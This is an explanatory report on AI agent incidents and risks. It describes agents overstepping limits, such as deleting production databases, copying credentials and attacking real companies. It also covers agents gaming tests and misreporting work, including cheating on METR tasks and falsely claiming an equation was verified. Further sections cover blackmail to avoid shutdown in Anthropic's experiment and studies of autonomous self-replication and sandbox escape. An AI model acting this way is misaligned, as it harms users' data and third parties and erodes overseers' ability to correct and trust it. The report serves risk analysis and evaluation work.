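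A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes it in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it took from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control of the company's account at Railway, which hosted the data. One command deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume.

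The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not checked. It also cited a rule in its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested. As written, the rule applied only to git commands, which manage versions of code, and not to deleting a volume. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, while rental firms served customers whose bookings had vanished. Railway later recovered the data, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that both companies confirmed this.

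Crane blamed Railway for issuing tokens that users could not restrict. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating one did not make the option obvious (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but could not undo one made through its programming interface. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

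Both cases look mainly like mistakes, since losing live data did not help with either user's task. The PocketOS agent's account also fits what it did, and overconfidence makes unchecked guesses more likely. But a mistaken belief explains only why the agents deleted the wrong data, not why one acted during a freeze or why the other used a token that nobody had offered it. Without reruns of either agent, we cannot tell whether knowing the correct facts would have stopped them.

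### How training can favour results over rules

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more likely. For a coding task, the reward usually comes from a program that checks the result. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes the check, s the chance that a forbidden shortcut passes, and d the chance that the grader catches the shortcut and withholds the reward. On average, training favours the shortcut when

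s × (1 − d) > h

Suppose an honest repair passes 30% of the time, and rewriting the test passes 90% of the time if undetected. The grader then has to catch more than two-thirds of the rewritten tests for honest repairs to score higher on average. If the task is impossible, an honest repair never passes, so any shortcut that sometimes goes undetected scores higher. A rule against rewriting tests doesn't change this comparison unless the grader enforces it.

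*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of Alibaba's coding agent ROME, also warns that an agent can learn to exploit the checker instead of solving the task if tests are brittle or instructions are ambiguous.

The best experimental support comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged such exploits, then gave it a simulated hacking exercise with no honest solution. The variant attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

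The evidence from ordinary training is less clear. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model recognised a rule, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the rule, and found them in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes for five models. In 42% of the flagged episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model argued that the tests would not check for the violation. But the rate stayed flat or fell during training, whereas one would expect it to rise if training had been steadily rewarding the habit. Exploitable training environments can evidently produce rule-breaking, but they may not explain most of it.

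### Rule-breaking in ordinary work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three incidents from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and force-deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone.

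In another case, a job could not read its files, so the agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to a different machine to get the job running. The user had asked it to keep the job going but had not authorised it to search for or copy credentials. In the last case, the agent changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it knew it had not.

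OpenAI attributes such behaviour to agents' eagerness to finish the task and their habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. This tendency can be stronger when the system prompt stresses persistence, which suggests that the agents are pursuing the user's goal too hard rather than a goal of their own.

To estimate how common this is, OpenAI had the model continue recorded internal coding sessions and graded the results for severity. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the Level 3 rate was about 1 in 400, higher than for GPT-5.5. If that carried over to ordinary work, a programmer who assigned 20 tasks a day would encounter one such action about every four working weeks. Level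 4 actions must be part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen them only in artificial examples it built to test its monitor.

### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In all four, the agent's task was to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. The agent was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection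 open.

The most serious case involved Mythos 5. It learned that a user at the invented target company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered, so it set out to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. To do this, it searched at length for a usable email address and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably run by security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database.

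Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had rerun the sessions from points just before the harmful actions and concluded that its earlier claims about what the models believed had been too strong.

When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the share of Mythos 5's replies acknowledging that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by that route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This behavior is closer to using forbidden means than to making an honest mistake.

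Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and wrote plainly that the site was real, but it misjudged what it was permitted to do, downloading user records and deleting an account.

| Text added before the rerun | Share of reruns that acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
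| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

The third case involved an unreleased research model, which attacked neighbouring computers after a timer had shut down its practice target. Anthropic reran the case with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. An agent whose attack served a separate goal would probably not have quit or tried to give up.

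Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence in any of the four incidents. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check. Such cases seem rare, as a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

In another incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised the test.

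### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

The ROME case is the best-known possible example of an agent acting on a goal of its own. The developers' paper does not fully support the usual account, in which ROME escaped from its training environment to mine cryptocurrency.

According to *Let It Flow*, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to probe the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, both coming from the training servers. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. They then matched the times of the alerts to episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address, which can let an outside computer in past the firewall. They also found that it had used GPU chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts included no instruction to open a tunnel or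 mine cryptocurrency.

The agent crossed the boundary of its environment, but it mined on chips it already had. The paper does not link the tunnel to the mining or report that ROME copied itself anywhere.

The developers call both actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, meaning steps that serve some other end. They don't explain how mining would have earned ROME any reward, and they say the tasks did not require it. They also published none of the relevant logs, so outsiders can't tell whether ROME wrote a mining program or ran one that came bundled with other software. Writing one would be some evidence of a goal that nobody gave it, while running a bundled one could be a simple mistake.

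### Blackmail in an invented company

The main experimental evidence for the third cause comes from an older study, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), in which Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent has instructions to promote American competitiveness, a goal the company is abandoning. It reads in one email that an executive will shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it, and in others that the executive is having an affair.

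| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The agent might have used blackmail only as a forbidden means to its assigned goal, since a shutdown would have ended its work on that goal. Anthropic therefore also tested a version in which the replacement would share the agent's goal. Some models still resorted to blackmail, which is better evidence that they were acting to avoid replacement itself. They did not resort to blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

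Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. In Anthropic's simulated copies of the 2026 hacking exercises, by contrast, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake. The results probably differ because a model that suspects a blackmail test has reason to behave well, while one that thinks a hacking target is simulated can conclude that no one will get hurt. A model that recognises a test can therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use.

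Critics object that the scenario is contrived. It gives the agent a secret, a deadline and almost no other way to avoid replacement, so blackmail is the obvious next step in the story. A language model might take that step just by continuing the text plausibly, without any lasting goal. Anthropic acknowledged that it had limited the agent's options and placed the key facts unusually close together. It also said in its post, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part, that it knew of no such case in real use.

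The reply is that the experiment tests whether a limit holds under pressure, and a limit should hold even when no easier options remain. For example, we still expect a person with no honest way to keep a job not to commit blackmail. This reply has since become stronger, because a timer and a broken quit command left real agents with no honest way to finish, in situations nobody had contrived. But it shows only that the limit can fail. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often an agent in an ordinary office would resort to blackmail.

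Later models have shown little sign of the third cause outside such experiments. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 mostly involved models that were too persistent in pursuing their assigned task.

### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

Tests cover only a few of the contexts a model can encounter, and over a long session an agent's own actions create a context that no tester wrote. Mythos 5, for example, took 1,881 actions in the session in which it published its package.

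Anthropic measured how much that accumulated text mattered, using the same model weights throughout. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the session one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

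As a result, a model can pass its tests and still surprise its developers. Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, while noting that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The tests had not included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. When Anthropic built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The table compares that exercise with a set of ordinary technical tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

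| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The differences between the columns are more informative than the rates themselves. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, so a developer who had run only the sandbox test would have thought it much safer than it was. Anthropic has since added both scenarios to its pre-release tests and expects that other gaps remain.

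## Whether an agent can copy itself and keep running

Autonomous replication, or self-replication, means that an agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, whoever controls the computers it runs on can still switch it off, but that does not stop any copies it has already started elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a copy as complete only if the agent has reproduced its model weights, its application code and the software environment they run in.

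Copying a weight file leaves the weights θ unchanged, so an agent that cannot modify itself could still end up running in many places. Given the same context, each copy follows the same policy π as the original, so it has the same abilities and the same tendency to refuse.

### Four stages and how models score on them

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides replication into four abilities. AISI's web page introducing the tests gives example tasks.

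| Stage | What the agent has to do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Get money or computers | Sign up for a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Weights | Get a model's weights out of the place that holds them | Move weights to another server past security measures of varying strength |
| Starting the copy | Install and run the model and harness on a new machine | Set up a copy that can then do the same task itself |
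| Staying in operation | Keep access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

An agent can skip the second stage if it has another way to use a model, such as an account with a company that sells access to one.

The tests contain 86 tasks in 20 families. Of the five models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 families, or on 9 when only the hardest variants counted. These scores are generous because a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 50%. Allowing ten attempts is fair for installing software, which an agent can retry, but less fair for stealing weights, because a failed attempt may alert the company that owns them.

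Models were good at renting cloud computers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But no model could pass a "know your customer" check, in which a financial company asks for a photo and proof of identity. Models also struggled to get their weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

Some of the failures may reflect what the models were inclined to do more than what they were capable of, so the scores could understate their ability. UK AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The scores could also overstate ability, because an agent that passes every task separately may still be unable to carry out the whole sequence. AISI therefore treats failure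 on the tests as evidence that a model can't replicate, but does not treat success as proof that it can.

Scores rose quickly on the 11 of the 20 families that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) followed over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were still better at getting money and computers than at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI thought these models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

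### The Palisade experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) told an agent to break into a server they had made vulnerable, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the model there, all in a single run. No RepliBench task covers this whole sequence. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The table shows seven of the ten models. Air and colleagues' headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused, so the last column gives the rates across all runs.

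| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
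| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models' weights are on their companies' servers, out of the agent's reach, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to copy instead. If Opus 4.6 succeeds, the result is a running Qwen agent, whose own success rate is 19%. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore applies to the first copy only. It measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a model on a computer it has broken into, which is one part of replication.

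The Claude models had more trouble running the copied model than breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, and copied the weights in 32 of them, but it got a working model in only six. Opus 4.6 did better mostly because it more often got the model to run once the files had arrived. The larger Qwen model most often failed earlier, when one agent had to hand the copying over to a second. Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to full context windows and slow transfers "rather than capability limits". This seems too generous, since an agent would also face context limits outside the laboratory, though a better harness might fix the problem.

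The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again until they ended the test. It broke into a server in the United States, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. Each machine already had an entry pointing to the next target, so no copy had to find a target itself.

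One successful chain is weak evidence of how often chains succeed. In a larger set of laboratory runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. It refused in none of the 114 runs at the second step but in 327 of 421 at the third, although the weights were the same. Copies therefore inherit their model's tendency to refuse, but whether they refuse depends heavily on the context. Anyone who deliberately releases such an agent can also fine-tune it beforehand to remove the refusals.

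A low success rate would not by itself stop the copies from multiplying. Their number grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes n attempts that each succeed with probability p, the condition is

n × p > 1

At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to replicate. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take less than a day. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a report that Air and colleagues cite. But the copy would need 17 vulnerable machines to attack, and its failed attempts would have to go unnoticed. Outside the laboratory, those two conditions would probably limit its spread far more than the success rate.

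### Weak targets and explicit instructions

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, still rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" and conflicting. It relies on two studies from 2025, treating RepliBench as evidence against the capability and a study by Pan, Dai and colleagues, in which a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70% of runs, as weak evidence for it. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the target machine, whereas RepliBench also required it to obtain money, get past security and keep running. The review mainly objects that neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period against realistic obstacles, and Palisade's experiment doesn't show that either.

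Palisade's targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, lacked the firewalls and intrusion alarms a company would normally have, and stored the passwords the agent needed where real applications seldom keep them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, used a more varied setting, an isolated network of 33 machines that ran different systems and were seeded with weaknesses common in real companies. In 15 week-long trials, a program built around an open-weight model copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, over up to seven generations. It also got into some machines through three flaws made public after the model's training data ended, which it could exploit because it could read the published warnings.

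These machines were also vulnerable by design, so the 61.8% does not predict how much of a real network such a program would reach. Guan and colleagues did not try to hide the program, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection.

Another common objection is that Palisade told its agents to replicate. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, who calls the result "a worm with a planner attached". The objection is right that the result doesn't show whether models tend to replicate without being told to. AISI has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, and the recorded attempts come from situations that gave the model a reason to. Air and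 colleagues cite work in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after fine-tuning on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

An agent could also copy itself as a forbidden way of completing an ordinary task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process repeatedly shuts down parts of it. An agent that responded by copying itself to more machines would be doing its assigned job badly, without any goal of surviving.

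The lack of spontaneous attempts by agents to copy themselves is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse by people. Criminals already release worms, and they can instruct an agent to copy itself. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the realistic near-term worry is attackers using agents to speed up familiar methods.

### Visible transfers and expensive hardware

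The Qwen3.5-122B weights take up about 119 gigabytes, so moving them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 16 minutes. Outside experts told Live Science that traffic on this scale would look suspicious on a monitored network. But servers with suitable chips tend to belong to organisations that run AI models, where people routinely move files of this size. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face, which nobody had suggested, instead of copying them from the first machine. Such a download would look even more like normal work.

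Hardware is the stronger objection. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour in total, and Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, at $1 to $2. An agent on stolen machines pays nothing, but it has to find them. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that have such chips and that current open-weight models can break into is probably the main bottleneck in practice. Watkins considers replication by something as powerful as Claude Mythos infeasible at present because of the resources it would need. (A copy running secretly on its developer's own computers would avoid this problem, a possibility the next section covers.)

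Two later experiments weaken the objection that copies would lack the hardware to run, though only for smaller models. In Guan and colleagues' network, only some machines needed a graphics chip, because copies on weaker machines sent their questions to a model running on a stronger one.

Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested cheap household devices for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team also connected 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. An agent running at that speed could get little programming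 done in a day, but it might still be able to spread.

Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, reaching all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests lacked some of the usual security steps, and Saxton reports that the researchers call the results an upper bound. The researchers also write that they do not yet have a full rogue replicator. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, with replication on household devices possible soon afterwards. They estimate that the number of copies might double every few days, far more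 slowly than Palisade's chain.

### Copying the files instead of the weights

An agent built on the OpenClaw harness has a much easier way to copy itself, because OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and memory in text files. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the files distinguishing one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth the size of the Qwen3.5-122B weights. The rest of the software is free to download.

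The post gives a harmless example. Alice asks her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account with a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files over and starts the new agent. Both agents use the same provider's model, so no weights have been copied and this is not replication under the stricter definition at the start of this section. But the copy has BobClaw's character, memory and instructions. The copy would become a problem if Alice lost track of it, or if it began paying its own bills.

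Planted instructions can spread between agents without any agent being copied. As Air and colleagues describe, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in 2024 that a prompt injection could make one AI application pass the same text on to others. The text can spread only where people are already running agents that read each other's output, and operators can stop it by removing the text or limiting what their agents may send.

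Copied files and copied weights can be stopped at different points.

| Who or what can stop it | An agent that copies its files | An agent that copies weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can refuse its requests | Has no part in running it |
| Hosting company | Can close its account, but almost any server will do as a replacement | Can close its account, and suitable servers are harder to replace |
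| Payment company | Can cut off the money for both the server and the model | Can cut off the money for servers, but not if the agent has stolen them |
| Network monitoring | Is unlikely to notice such a small transfer | May notice a large transfer or unusual chip use |
| Security repairs | Can fix or exploit flaws in the harness | Can close the flaws it spreads through and cancel stolen passwords |

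The model provider is the best place to intervene against an agent like BobClaw, because every action the agent takes depends on a reply from the provider's model. If the provider recognises the agent's requests and blocks them, all the copies that use its models stop at once. The agent could then switch to another provider, perhaps disguising its requests by splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. It could also switch to an open-weight model, which it could use without a provider's permission, but it would need somewhere to run the model. *Personality Self-Replicators* therefore predicts that shutting down such an agent could be anywhere from simple to very difficult.

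An agent that carries its own weights has no such central point. Each copy keeps working after the original is gone, so defenders have to find and disconnect them all. But the usual defences against worms still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and fixing known flaws. Partial success may not last. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of the Emotet malware. Police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

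Agents that copy their files have an advantage over identical copies of a model because each agent can edit its own instructions and pass the edited version on. If some edits make an agent better at finding money or avoiding notice, agents with those edits will become more common, whether or not any of them set out to spread. The population would adapt even though every model's weights stayed fixed. This is still a prediction, and it depends on copies surviving long enough for the differences to matter.

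### Why company frameworks play it down

Anthropic and OpenAI used to treat autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to what a model can do, at first listed replication as a trigger for stricter protections called ASL-3. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a checkpoint that did not require those protections, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

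Air and colleagues do not report the companies' reasons. The most plausible reason is that copying does little harm on its own. A study cited by Live Science argues that an agent's goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy. On this view, a company should set its thresholds on the abilities that cause harm, such as hacking, which a replicating agent would need anyway. Replication may also have seemed less urgent because models were still failing at several necessary steps when the companies made the first changes. That is a poor reason to remove a threshold, because keeping one that no model reaches does not delay anything.

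In Palisade's experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded four times in five at installing Qwen, but it never had access to its own weights. The commentary site Live in the Future therefore overstates the result when it says that Anthropic dropped replication only three months before Palisade reported that Anthropic's own model could do it. The only models that copied themselves in the experiment were Qwen models, which a release rule at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have covered.

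A better argument for keeping the threshold is that replication makes other harms hard to reverse. A developer can switch off a misbehaving agent and correct the problem only if no copies exist outside the developer's control. This gives companies a reason to treat replication separately even if copying does no damage by itself. Success on Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart, and a rise like that no longer triggers ASL-3 at Anthropic or delays a release at OpenAI. Anthropic still studies the risk, including in its work on household devices, but this research does not commit it to holding back a model.

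## How evaluators judge the risk

No test can cover every situation an agent will meet in use, so evaluators have to infer from limited results whether it is safe. They can argue that the agent cannot cause a particular harm, that it would not cause it, or that safeguards would prevent it.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot do the harm | Failure at a necessary step, by an agent with good tools, a large budget and every reason to try | A weak test set-up, or an agent that holds back |
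| The agent would not do it | Good behaviour in situations like those in real use, including ones where harm would help finish the task | An agent that recognises tests, or situations nobody tried |
| Safeguards would stop it | Trials in which skilled people try hard to defeat the safeguards and fail | An agent more skilled than the people in the trials |

Harm occurs only if all three claims are false, so one well-supported claim is enough. In symbols,

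P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and trying)

If each factor is 10%, the risk is 0.1%. But the last two factors concern an agent that can do the harm, and evaluators often have to estimate them from weaker agents. A stronger agent may be better at recognising tests and getting past safeguards. If that raises the last two factors to 50% each, the risk is 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

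Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment (unwanted aims or habits) that nobody has noticed. It thinks safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe if misalignment were known or appeared only in some contexts. It thinks this only "somewhat likely" if misalignment were pervasive and unnoticed, in which case its judgement about the models' behaviour would also have been wrong.

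### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR then started running the model on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons.

METR defines cheating on these tasks as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs that involved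 cheating.

| How the cheating runs count | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the suite's reliable range |

None of these figures isolates the model's ability to do the tasks honestly. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the run as a success gives credit for finding a flaw in the test, which is a different skill. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The standard figure of 11.3 hours is the least cautious of the three to use when arguing that the model cannot do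 some harm.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The inference is reasonable, but evaluators cannot tell from a trend whether a particular model departs from it.

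The evaluation focused on capability, which METR considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk at the time. METR also observed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found such incidents through extensive monitoring of its internal use and had shared them, because it thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions.

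On this argument, a successor that seems better behaved might be more worrying. Suppose a model causes 200 incidents and monitors catch half, so the company reports 100. If the company reports only 20 for the next model, that model may have caused 40 incidents, with monitors still catching half, or 200 again, with monitors catching only one in ten. Outsiders cannot tell which happened from the count alone, and METR notes that they would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

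### Tests that no longer set an upper limit

Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but they were not hard enough to provide one. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on the general trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

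In September, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5 after ten business days of access. METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The five test tasks included a set of conceptual arguments to evaluate and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

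The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own account of its tests, concludes that the model remains far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic reports that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing by METR was consistent with its conclusions. That testing does not confirm the conclusions, because METR had not set out to verify whether the model met a threshold.

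METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

### Low scores that understate ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Weak elicitation produces low scores even when the model is capable, as the experiments with harnesses and token budgets showed.

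Refusals can also hide what a model can do, as they did in Palisade's replication experiment. Anthropic therefore used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training in its test of covert influence campaigns. This version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

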